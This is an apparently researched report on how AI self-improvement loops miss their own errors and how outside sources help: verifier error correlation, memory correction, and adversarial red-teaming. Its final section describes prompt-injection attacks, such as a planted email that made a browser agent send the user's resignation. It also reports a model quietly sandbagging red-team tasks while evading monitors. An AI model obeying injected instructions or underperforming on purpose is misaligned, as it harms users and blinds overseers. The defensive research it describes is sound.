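# Methods for introducing outside objections into a system's self-improvement loop

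## How self-improvement loops work and why they miss their own errors

In a self-improvement loop, an AI system repeatedly produces work, receives a judgement of it, keeps lessons from the judgement and uses them in later work. Most such systems today are large language models, which learn to generate text from huge quantities of it, or agents, which developers build by giving these models tools such as a code editor. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), gives two reasons for interest in these loops. Expert-written training material is scarce and expensive, and once a model comes close to human skill in a field, it learns less from human feedback. A system that could grade its own work would avoid both problems.

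When one system both does the work and grades it, a gap in its knowledge can produce a wrong answer and then let that answer through. A blind spot is a kind of error that a system makes and does not detect when it checks its own work. In a loop, the harm extends beyond a single question because the wrong answer becomes a lesson that the system keeps using. An objection is a specific claim that a piece of work, a belief or a stored lesson is wrong or incomplete, and it could stop this process. To reach a blind spot, the objection has to come from an outside source, meaning anything other than the system's own judgement, such as an attacker, another model, a document or a person.

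### Produce, judge, keep, reuse

An agent that fixes bugs in a program can improve itself through such a loop. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also uses this example. The agent reads a bug report and writes a patch. In a purely self-judged loop, it then rereads the patch and decides whether the bug is gone; in a better-equipped loop, it runs the program's tests. After this judgement, it keeps either the successful patch as training material or a note such as "check for empty input first". When a similar bug turns up, the kept material shapes the new patch, and the cycle starts again with a slightly different system.

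Yang and colleagues divide the same cycle into five parts: collecting data, selecting it, training on it, refining answers at the time of use, and evaluating throughout. They count a loop as self-improvement even if a separate verifier or teacher model does the judging, as long as no person has to step in each round. A loop can therefore run automatically and still take objections from outside.

Whatever the loop keeps from a judgement is a lesson, and it can live in two places. One is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Here the system generates many answers, selects the ones it judges good, and trains on the selection. The lesson then affects everything the model does afterwards, and nobody can open the weights and strike it out. The other place is a memory of written notes. The weights stay fixed, and the system reads the relevant notes before it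 starts a new task. An engineer can inspect a bad note and delete it, if anyone notices that it is bad. (Some systems also rewrite the program code around the model. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, who sort loops by what they modify, observe that even these still lean on external benchmarks to tell whether a change was an improvement.)

Both forms have well-known precursors. In Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises its own answers against a written list of principles, rewrites them, and then trains on the results. Self-Refine, from Madaan and colleagues in 2023, uses no training. One model drafts an answer, then comments on it and revises it for several rounds. Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues introduced the same year, adds a memory. After a failed attempt, the agent writes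 a short reflection and reads it before trying again.

### Why a system approves its own mistakes

The simplest reason these loops miss their own errors is that the model uses the same knowledge to answer and to check. A model that has the wrong date for a treaty will write that date and find nothing wrong when it rereads its answer. Tayal and colleagues make the general point that internal feedback cannot identify the missing information when an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge.

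In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and estimated their leniency, the probability that a judge accepts a wrong answer. The models that solved more problems were better judges overall, but they were also more lenient towards wrong answers from themselves or closely related models. Training models to reason at length increased this leniency, probably because such models already check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the solutions from one family of reasoning models and 73% from another, against 1–2% for two older families. An error in a reasoning model's final answer has often already passed one check by that model, so a second check of the same kind is unlikely to catch it.

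Models also seem to defend their own drafts. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models rate the same action as safer and more correct when it appears in their own earlier turn than when a user presents it in a new conversation, and that allowing more reasoning did not reliably help. The size of the effect seems to vary by task, since *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports no significant difference between models reviewing their work in the original session and in a fresh one.

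Finally, a model gains no new evidence by reviewing its own answer. The question and the weights are the same, and the only addition is an instruction to reconsider. That instruction can change the answer, but nothing in it directs the model towards the correct one.

### What happens when models check themselves

In the classic demonstration, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, criticise their answer, and then answer again. On grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. The sample was 200 questions, so the total fall was only 13 answers, but accuracy fell for every model they tried. GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% on a multiple-choice test of common sense, where the wrong options were plausible enough that a model prompted to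 criticise its answer could switch to one of them.

Huang and colleagues traced several of the gains reported in earlier work, including Reflexion's, to the use of correct answers during the experiment. The procedure stopped revising as soon as the answer was right, so a right answer could never be revised into a wrong one. In this report's terms, those systems were receiving the most minimal kind of outside objection, "this is wrong, try again". Self-Refine had a different problem. On one task, its feedback prompt spelled out requirements that the first prompt had left vague. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before self-correction and 75.1 after it.

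These models are long obsolete, and the result left open whether they could not recognise their errors or merely did not. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated the two possibilities by placing the same wrong answer either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, with everything else identical. It then counted how often the model reached the correct answer. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the models corrected far fewer errors in their own replies than in the user's messages, with an average relative shortfall of 64.5%. For example, a model that corrects 80 of 100 errors in the user's message and 28 of the same 100 in its own reply has a shortfall of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The shortfall measures how much of its ability to correct errors a model fails to use, not the share of all errors it misses.

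Tsui attributes the shortfall to training data. The example answers typically used for training include almost no cases of someone changing course partway through, so models do not learn to do it. Adding the word "Wait" after the wrong answer removed 89.3% of the shortfall. Reasoning models, whose training data contains many such reversals, showed little or no shortfall.

So the 64.5% figure is weak evidence about the strongest current systems, which are reasoning models. Another result from the same study matters more for a self-improvement loop. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models as someone else's. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to catch, and it is unclear how many of the rest it could have caught. Still, the result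 suggests that presenting a system's work as someone else's will help it catch perhaps one in ten of the errors it missed. For most of the rest, the loop probably needs a source that knows something different or can test something the system did not.

Tests published in 2026, on older models as well as new ones, give a mixed picture, and most of the mixture comes down to arithmetic. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy from one round of self-revision as

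$$\Delta = (1-a)\,R - a\,H$$

where *a* is the share of answers that were right at the start, *R* is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *H* is the share of right answers that it spoils. A model that starts at 50% gains whenever it repairs at a higher rate than it spoils. One that starts at 90% has to repair at nine times the rate at which it spoils merely to break even. In Zhang's data on 29 open models and three benchmarks, revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Even the successes had a price. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on the mathematics problems while spoiling 19.1% of the answers it had right.

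In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two commercial models 116 recent programming-contest problems and asked each to review its own solutions without running them. Claude Opus 4.7 had solved 106. Its self-review fixed three of the ten failures but broke three correct solutions, so its score stayed at 91.4%. GPT-5.5 had solved only 83. Its self-review fixed 21 failures and broke six correct solutions, which raised its score from 71.6% to 84.5%. Three fixes and three breakages are weak evidence for any claim about Opus in particular, but the formula predicts this result for a model that starts with such a high score.

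*SIRIS* (2026) tests research judgement in still newer models. The models decide whether a recommendation still holds when the simulator behind it contains errors, and then review their decision. Review corrected 31 choices by GPT-5.6 Sol and introduced 10 new errors. For GPT-5.6 Terra, it corrected 17 and introduced 15. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol also improved, mainly by restoring sound recommendations that they had dropped at first. Current models can therefore sometimes correct themselves, but the gain varies a good deal between models from the same generation.

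Some reported gains come from how replies are scored rather than from corrections. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates real changes of answer from changes in whether the scoring program can find an answer in the text. If the length limit cut off the first reply before its answer but not the second, measured accuracy rises even though the reasoning is no better.

### How wrong answers get into the memory

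The studies so far concern single answers. To see what self-judging does to a loop, suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 30 wrong. It then judges its own answers and stores one lesson for each answer it accepts. It accepts 63 of the 70 right answers (90%) and 12 of the 30 wrong ones (a leniency of 40%). The memory then holds 75 lessons, 12 of them wrong.

If an outside source objects to half of those 12 wrong lessons and to none of the correct ones, and the system drops those 6, then 69 lessons remain and 6 of them are wrong. If the source has the same blind spots as the system, it objects to nothing, and all 12 stay.

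| Who judges | Lessons stored | Wrong lessons | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| The system itself | 75 | 12 | 16% |
| The system, plus a source that catches half of what it missed | 69 | 6 | 9% |
| The system, plus a source with the same blind spots | 75 | 12 | 16% |

In general, if *e* is the share of wrong answers, *L* the leniency and *A* the share of right answers that the judge accepts, the share of wrong lessons is

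$$\frac{eL}{eL + (1-e)A}$$

Self-judging does help in this example, nearly halving the share of errors. Lu and colleagues define a verifier's gain as the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of the answers it receives, which here is 84% minus 70%, or 14 points. The gain disappears if *L* rises to equal *A*, because the judge then accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

The formula also shows why a better system does not automatically store a smaller share of wrong lessons. Stronger models tend to be more lenient toward their own mistakes. If a successor gets only 10 of 100 wrong but has a leniency of 70%, it stores 88 lessons, 7 of which (8%) are wrong. With the old leniency, the share would have been 5%.

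The table doesn't show which 12 errors remain. They are the ones that looked right to the system, not a random sample of the original 30. If they looked right because of a blind spot, running the same judge again will pass most of them again. They also stay in the memory, where later work can build on them and produce more wrong notes.

The example also generously assumes that a correct judgement yields a useful lesson. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested that step by itself. They gave small models their own faulty reasoning and the correct answer, asked them to write a hint that did not reveal the answer, and then set the same question again with the hint attached. Accuracy rose by only 4.4% on average, and longer hints went with smaller gains. The models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may well write better notes. But the experiment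 shows that knowing that an answer is wrong is a different skill from knowing what to write down about it. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of six frontier models, similarly found that what a model writes about its own error can differ from its accuracy and confidence in other sessions, so a self-critical note is poor evidence of improvement.

### Where self-judging is enough

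A system arguably doesn't need outside objections on every task. On some tasks, output that looks right to a careful reader is nearly always right, so the system can evaluate its own output.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) makes this case with five models. Its best example is a logic puzzle called SAT, in which the solver must set variables to true or false so that a long formula holds. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked mechanically. Self-correction removed about 66% of the models' errors on these puzzles and changed a right answer to a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's accuracy rose from 97% to 100%. On a broader set of reasoning tasks, gains also tended to be larger when answers were easier to verify, though two language models rated how verifiable each task was. Lu and colleagues likewise found that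 verification helped most in mathematics and logic, and least where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it.

Results were much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Stav and colleagues gave it to four of the same models, with Gemini 2.5 Pro replacing Gemini 3 Pro Preview. By their published counts, more than four in five of each model's wrong answers stayed wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected a wrong answer on 10.6% of the questions and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 9.3%.

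This narrows the case for outside objections but does not eliminate it. A loop that works on puzzles with mechanical checks, or on code with thorough tests, may need few of them. A loop that stores facts, diagnoses, research judgements or advice has no such check, and its own judgement of what looks right is in doubt. Even there, an outside source that only removes errors from the system's memory may not teach it to do anything new.

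Four kinds of outside source are in use. In adversarial probing, people or a trained attacker model search for inputs on which the system fails. Another model, preferably one from a different developer, can review the system's work, in the hope that its training left it with different gaps. Contradicting retrieval looks for documents that would refute the system's current answer or belief. Human reviewers, chosen because they differ from the system and from one another, can object from their own expertise and experience.

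## Testing whether an outside source makes different errors

An outside source helps with a blind spot only if it is right where the system is wrong. Who developed the source and how accurate it is overall are weak predictors of this, so it's worth measuring this directly before a loop relies on the source. The test needs a few hundred tasks with known answers and a little arithmetic.

### Running the test

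The tasks should resemble the ones the loop actually handles, and the correct answers must come from neither the system nor the candidate source. The system and the source each answer every task separately. The tester then records a 1 for each wrong answer and a 0 for each right one, which gives two columns of numbers. Error correlation, the degree to which two judges are wrong on the same items, is the ordinary correlation between the columns:

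$$\varphi = \frac{p_{\text{both}} - p_1 p_2}{s_1 s_2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two error rates, and $p_{\text{both}}$ is the share of items that both judges get wrong. The standard deviations of the two columns are $s_1$ and $s_2$, where a column with error rate $p$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The value is 0 when shared errors are as common as they would be by chance, and 1 when both judges are wrong on exactly the same items.

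Suppose a system gets 90 of 300 tasks wrong, and two candidate sources answer the same tasks.

| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the source got wrong | 60 | 105 |
| Tasks both got wrong | 40 | 45 |
| Shared errors expected by chance | 18 | 31.5 |
| Error correlation | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| System errors the source got right | 50 of 90 | 45 of 90 |
| Tasks only the source got wrong | 20 | 60 |

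Source B's errors are less correlated with the system's, yet B is the worse choice. It could correct fewer of the system's errors, and it would dispute three times as many correct answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain this by rearranging the formula:

$$p_{\text{both}} = p_1 p_2 + \varphi\, s_1 s_2$$

The first term depends only on the error rates, and the second depends on the correlation. The two terms are 6% and 7.3% of the tasks for source A, and 10.5% and 4.5% for source B. Source B's lower correlation doesn't make up for its higher error rate.

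If the source will review finished work, the test should also have it review finished work and should record its wrong verdicts. For reviewers who list defects, the overlap between their lists serves a similar purpose. A source that answers independently on the test may do worse as a reviewer. Gorbett and colleagues, who had models judge fixed claims, warn that errors may correlate more when one model judges text that another has written.

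With 300 tasks, the correlation for source A has a margin of error of roughly 0.1 either way. That is precise enough to tell a nearly independent source from a near copy, but not to rank two similar candidates.

### How many votes a panel is worth

A loop with several outside sources needs a figure for the whole group. If *k* judges have equally variable errors and an average pairwise correlation of φ, the variance of their average error is (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)/*k* times that of a single judge. For *n* independent judges it would be 1/*n* times. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes, meaning how many fully independent judges the panel is worth:

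$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

Three judges with a mean correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.39), or about 1.7, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The formula comes from survey sampling. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied it to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. For MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For AlphaNLI, they picked the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

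| Dataset | Effective votes, nine models | Accuracy of the panel's majority | Accuracy of the best single model | Effective votes, ten simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 5.79 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 4.78 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 4.03 |

The panel did no better than its best member, except on MNLI, where its 0.2-point lead was within noise. In a simulation where the nine models kept their individual error patterns but erred independently, the majority vote on MNLI was right about 94% of the time. In the real panel, all nine members were right on 290 items and wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one item that all nine got wrong. More sophisticated vote weighting barely helped. Using only the best member works better on two of the three datasets, but identifying that member requires labelled answers.

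Ambiguous sentences, where an "error" may just be a minority reading, explain at most some of the overlap. On MNLI items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. On a separate test with fixed correct answers, it was worth 1.99.

The human figures need more caution. For each item, Kohli drew ten labels from the pooled answers and treated the annotators as interchangeable, without following any individual from item to item. The result therefore describes strangers picked at random from a large crowd, and ten colleagues with the same training could share many more errors. Random slips also raise the figure, since people rarely make the same slip on the same item. The human advantage is plausible, but its size for an actual team of reviewers is unknown.

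Newer models seem no more independent. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found mean correlations of 0.46 on a mix of benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder one.

Chen also proves that pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the sources are wrong at once, which matters for a self-improvement loop. Suppose judge A is wrong on tasks 1 and 2 out of four, and judge B on tasks 1 and 3. If judge C is wrong on tasks 2 and 3, the judges are never all wrong on the same task. If C is wrong on tasks 1 and 4 instead, all three are wrong on task 1. In both cases, each judge is wrong on half the tasks and every pair shares exactly one error, so all the pairwise correlations are zero.

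Pairwise correlations can understate how often all the sources fail on the same task. In a pool of 67 models, all of them missed 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. None of the available sources could correct the system on such problems. An estimate based on 17 problems is rough, but counting these shared failures requires no extra labelling once the labelled sample exists.

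### Why a different origin is not enough

A source from another company still needs the test, because it may make the same errors as the system. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a vote among the programs decides the output. This should be highly reliable if the programs fail independently, which software engineers assumed they would.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference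 program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when independent failures would have produced roughly 126. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases. Around half of the faults involved two or more programs, and the common faults appeared in programs from both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds. The programmers had not copied one another, and Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people into the same mistake.

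The experiment covered one short program, written only by students, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method's reliability may be lower than it would be if versions failed independently, not that the method never works. Proponents of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The question has become current again because, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people are experimenting with many versions of a program now that language models write code cheaply.

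Language models have more in common than those students did, since their training data overlaps. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used published answers from two leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices among the wrong options. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42% against 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

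The choice of wrong answer matters because disagreement between two judges can prompt someone to check the work, and judges that give the same wrong answer don't disagree. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked the errors they shared with it as correct. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong where its own were wrong. Similarly, a weaker model used as a source of objections in a loop is likely to miss errors it shares with the system and to object to some correct work.

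Choosing a source from another developer lowers the correlation a little. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same family averaged about 0.44 and pairs from different families 0.39, though the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. Gorbett and colleagues tested how much this helps, using 15 open models and simple classifiers that extract a verdict on each claim from a model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing across families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair is far more informative than knowing who made the models.

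### What a source must do to correct a memory

In a self-improvement loop, an uncorrected error affects later work. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) studied agents that store each task with their answer and a score, then consult similar past cases when a new task arrives. Without an answer key, the agent grades its own answers, so wrong answers enter the memory with scores that are too high.

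Those scores can do harm in two ways. If the memory ranks cases by score, cases with inflated scores come up more often. If it ranks them only by similarity but shows the agent the scores, wrong cases come up no more often, but the agent gives them more weight. Either way, wrong memories cause new errors, which the agent also grades leniently.

Asadolahi and colleagues describe this with a short model. Let *p* be the share of trusted memories that are wrong. The agent's error rate is then

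$$e(p) = e_0 + \kappa p$$

where $e_0$ is its error rate with a clean memory and κ is how much bad memories hurt it. Putting this rate into the earlier formula for the share of wrong lessons gives the share of wrong answers among the newly trusted memories. As before, *L* is the agent's leniency and *A* the share of right answers that it accepts.

They measured these quantities on an agent that writes database queries: $e_0$ = 0.32, κ = 0.38, *L* = 0.76 and *A* = 0.90. For an agent that starts with a clean memory, the formula predicts that 28% of the trusted cases will be wrong. Putting that figure back into the formula gives 39%, then 43%, and the sequence levels off at 45%. In the agent's real memory, 42% of the trusted cases were wrong. Feedback through the memory had raised the error rate to about one and a half times what lenient grading alone would have produced, but the rate did not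 keep growing until the memory was full of errors.

The models were less lenient on factual questions, but Claude Haiku 4.5 still accepted 31% of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4 accepted 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini accepted 54%. The procedure for establishing the correct answers differed between the models, so the figures can't be used to rank them.

To repair such a memory, a verifier needs scores that track the truth and errors that are uncorrelated with those in the self-grades. If *U* is the truth (1 for a correct memory, 0 for a wrong one), *r* is the self-grade and *V* is the verifier's score, then the self-grade's error is *b* = *r* − *U* and the verifier's is ν = *V* − *U*. The correlation between *V* and *U* must be high, and the correlation between ν and *b* must be near zero.

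Asadolahi and colleagues derive both conditions from what happens when a loop moves its stored scores towards the verifier's. Let *B* be the variance of the self-grade's error. Let β be the slope with which the verifier's error follows it, and *N* the variance of whatever verifier error is left over. The most variance that the correction can remove is

$$\frac{(1-\beta)^2B^2}{(1-\beta)^2B + N}$$

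When *N* = *B*, the correction removes half of the variance at β = 0 and a fifth at β = 0.5. At β = 1, it removes nothing, however small the leftover error is.

They then compared verifiers on a memory of 300 factual answers by Claude Haiku 4.5. Each verifier could only lower scores, and all used the same rule to do so. The correlation between stored scores and truth started at 0.22, and the last column shows how much each verifier changed it.

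| Verifier | Correlation of its errors with the self-grade's | Correlation of its scores with the truth | Change after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, answering repeatedly | −0.03 | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| Same model as adversarial judge | 0.36 | 0.22 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.11 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.18 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | +0.10 |
| Average of the three GPT-5.4 models | 0.33 | 0.20 | +0.05 |
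| Retrieval of outside evidence | 0.05 | 0.76 | +0.59 |

Answering repeatedly produced nearly independent errors but almost no information about the truth. The larger GPT-5.4 models provided more information but tended to be wrong about the same memories as Haiku. Pooling the three did not help, and when all three agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. Only retrieval met both conditions, and it raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.81. A verifier with access to the correct answers reached 0.97 under the same rule.

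Asadolahi and colleagues' correction method, LUCID, lowers the score of a suspect memory without changing its content. They tested it on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that an agent answers by writing SQL database queries. The checks in this test used no retrieval. A memory lost its score if its query crashed, timed out, gave varying results, returned nothing for a question that should have an answer, or searched for a name that did not appear in the question. About 90% of the flagged memories were wrong.

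Over two runs, the corrected agent answered an average of 56.9% of the questions correctly. The same agent got 54.0% with uncorrected self-grades and 52.4% without a memory. Compared with having no memory, the badly polluted memory raised accuracy by 1.6 points and the corrected one raised it by 4.5.

These are some of the most direct results on outside correction in a loop, but the evidence is narrow. The verifier comparison used one main memory bank, which was an extreme case because only 15 of the 144 memories that Haiku had graded as correct actually were. All the judges from another vendor were GPT-5.4 models, so a judge from a third developer might do better. Factual questions also suit retrieval, because a document can settle them. The database experiment used execution checks, so nobody has yet shown in this setting that the winning verifier improves an agent's later work. The gain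 in that experiment was 1.9 points in one run and 3.9 in the other, so its size is uncertain.

### When no labelled sample exists

Agreement between judges is a poor substitute for correct answers. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 50 attempts at each of a set of graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's attempts at a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an older model, and this result concerns its agreement with itself, but different models can also agree and be wrong, as the unanimous GPT-5.4 judges were.

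More judges or better statistics cannot solve this. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all of them share. If every judge gives long answers one point too many, the scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were one point better, so no analysis of the scores can tell the two cases apart. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the panel, such as a person's verdict or the result of running a program.

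Even then, the outside reference may contain mistakes. When it rates an answer too low, every judge seems to have rated that answer too high, so noise in the reference looks like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab propose using two references whose mistakes are unrelated. The tester measures the judges' errors against each reference and computes the covariance between the two sets of measurements, which cancels out the references' separate mistakes. An exact checker and a held-out judge suit this method better than two similar language models.

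Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test that needs no reference answers. It uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims has made an error, so if the system and the source both do this on the same pair, they share an error. Suppose they jointly accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also jointly accept the true one. The test then shows a shared error rate of at least 6%. It misses the other 4 pairs, in which both accept only the false claim.

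On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but the test could prove only that 2% to 11% were. It can therefore rule out a bad source but can't confirm that a source is good. The test also fails if both claims in a pair are true or both are false, so someone has to check the pairs of claims.

A team without labels can still favour sources that rely on different evidence. Asadolahi and colleagues argue that a verifier's errors are likely to be independent of the system's if the verifier reads something the system's beliefs did not shape, such as a document or the behaviour of a running program. This is a reason to try such a source first, though if the system writes the search query, its assumptions could still affect the results.

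Meanwhile, the team can start building the missing sample. Kohli's estimates stabilized at around 200 to 300 items. Experts can often label that many within a reasonable budget, and in some fields later events provide the answers for free. The items should be selected at random and include cases where the system and the source agree, because labelling only their disagreements would miss every case where both gave the same wrong answer.

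## Probing the system with an adversary

Adversarial probing uses the system's own behaviour as evidence of a failure. If someone writes an email that makes an assistant forward private files, nobody has to trust that person's judgement to see that the assistant can fail this way. An attacker can therefore help even if it shares many of the system's errors, as long as it searches widely and something else recognises the failures it finds.

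Most of the research concerns security. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce harmful content it should refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them instead of its user's request. Companies use the term "red-teaming" for authorised attacks on their own systems.

### From a definition of failure to retraining

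The tester first has to define failure precisely enough for a program to apply the definition thousands of times. "The agent behaves badly" is too vague, but "the agent sends a message that the user did not request" can work. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) had a language model expand each attack goal into specific examples. Some examples drifted so far from the original goal that no attack succeeded, because the detector still checked for the original behaviour.

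Next, the tester needs an attacker, which can be a hired person, an existing model instructed to attack, or a model trained for the job. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found that more capable models write more effective injections but that safety-trained ones may refuse to write any. They also found that attacks optimised on small open models failed to transfer to frontier models such as GPT-5, so testers should develop attacks against the real target or a close copy.

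A low success rate can mean that the attack was weak rather than that the target is robust. Removing a model's refusals isn't enough to make it a good attacker. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the same 14-billion-parameter model, each limited to one message per attack on GPT-4.1. The version without refusals succeeded on 25.5% of the goals in one benchmark, and the version trained to attack succeeded on 79.5%. An attacker may also underperform without any visible sign. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behaviour in one of the company's models.

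The attacker then runs against the target, usually adjusting its attempts after each response, and a judge decides which attempts succeeded. Simple rules for judging success can produce errors. One benchmark counts an attack as successful if a particular word appears in the reply, even inside another word, so "indicate" counts as a hit for "cat". In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) checked 1,024 replies by hand and found that this rule had wrongly counted 67 as successes. A stricter rule, which required nine verdicts from three language models to agree, made no errors on the same replies. In a self-improvement loop, the system trains on every wrongly counted success, which is a false objection to something that was correct.

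Real successes become training material. The trainer usually pairs each attacked input with the response the system should have given and the one the attacker wanted. An earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, trained on such pairs while also keeping the model close to its original behaviour, so that it stayed useful. But it did so on the attacked inputs, where the original behaviour was the problem. Chen and colleagues changed the target to

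$$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{attacked}}) = \pi_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

Here π is the probability a model assigns to each possible response. The ideal model responds to an attacked input exactly as the original model would respond to the same input without the attack. The trainer can compute the right-hand side because it made the attacked inputs by adding attacks to clean ones.

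After training, the tester tries new attacks, along with ordinary requests to check that the system isn't resisting attacks simply by refusing everything. The attacker then starts again on the updated system.

### OpenAI's loop for its browser agent

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated loop for finding and fixing Atlas's failures.

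The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, a method that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. It can send a draft attack to a simulator, which plays out how the browser agent would respond and returns a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions. The trace shows where the attack went wrong, not only that it failed. The attacker can revise the draft and rerun the simulation several times before it settles on a final version. OpenAI doesn't disclose these traces to outsiders, which gives its attacker an advantage over the ones they build.

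In one example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. Other attacks took tens or hundreds of steps.

OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, prioritizing the attacks that currently work. By December 2025, it had released one such version to all Atlas users. Engineers also use the traces to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model, and they can feed techniques seen in real attacks back into the loop.

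The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. But OpenAI gave no success rates from before or after retraining, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), published seven months later, reports numbers for a successor system and for GPT models in general rather than Atlas. It describes an attacker that trained alongside a varied collection of defender models. The attacker earned a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and completing their original task. OpenAI then used the trained attacker to generate training attacks for GPT-5.6.

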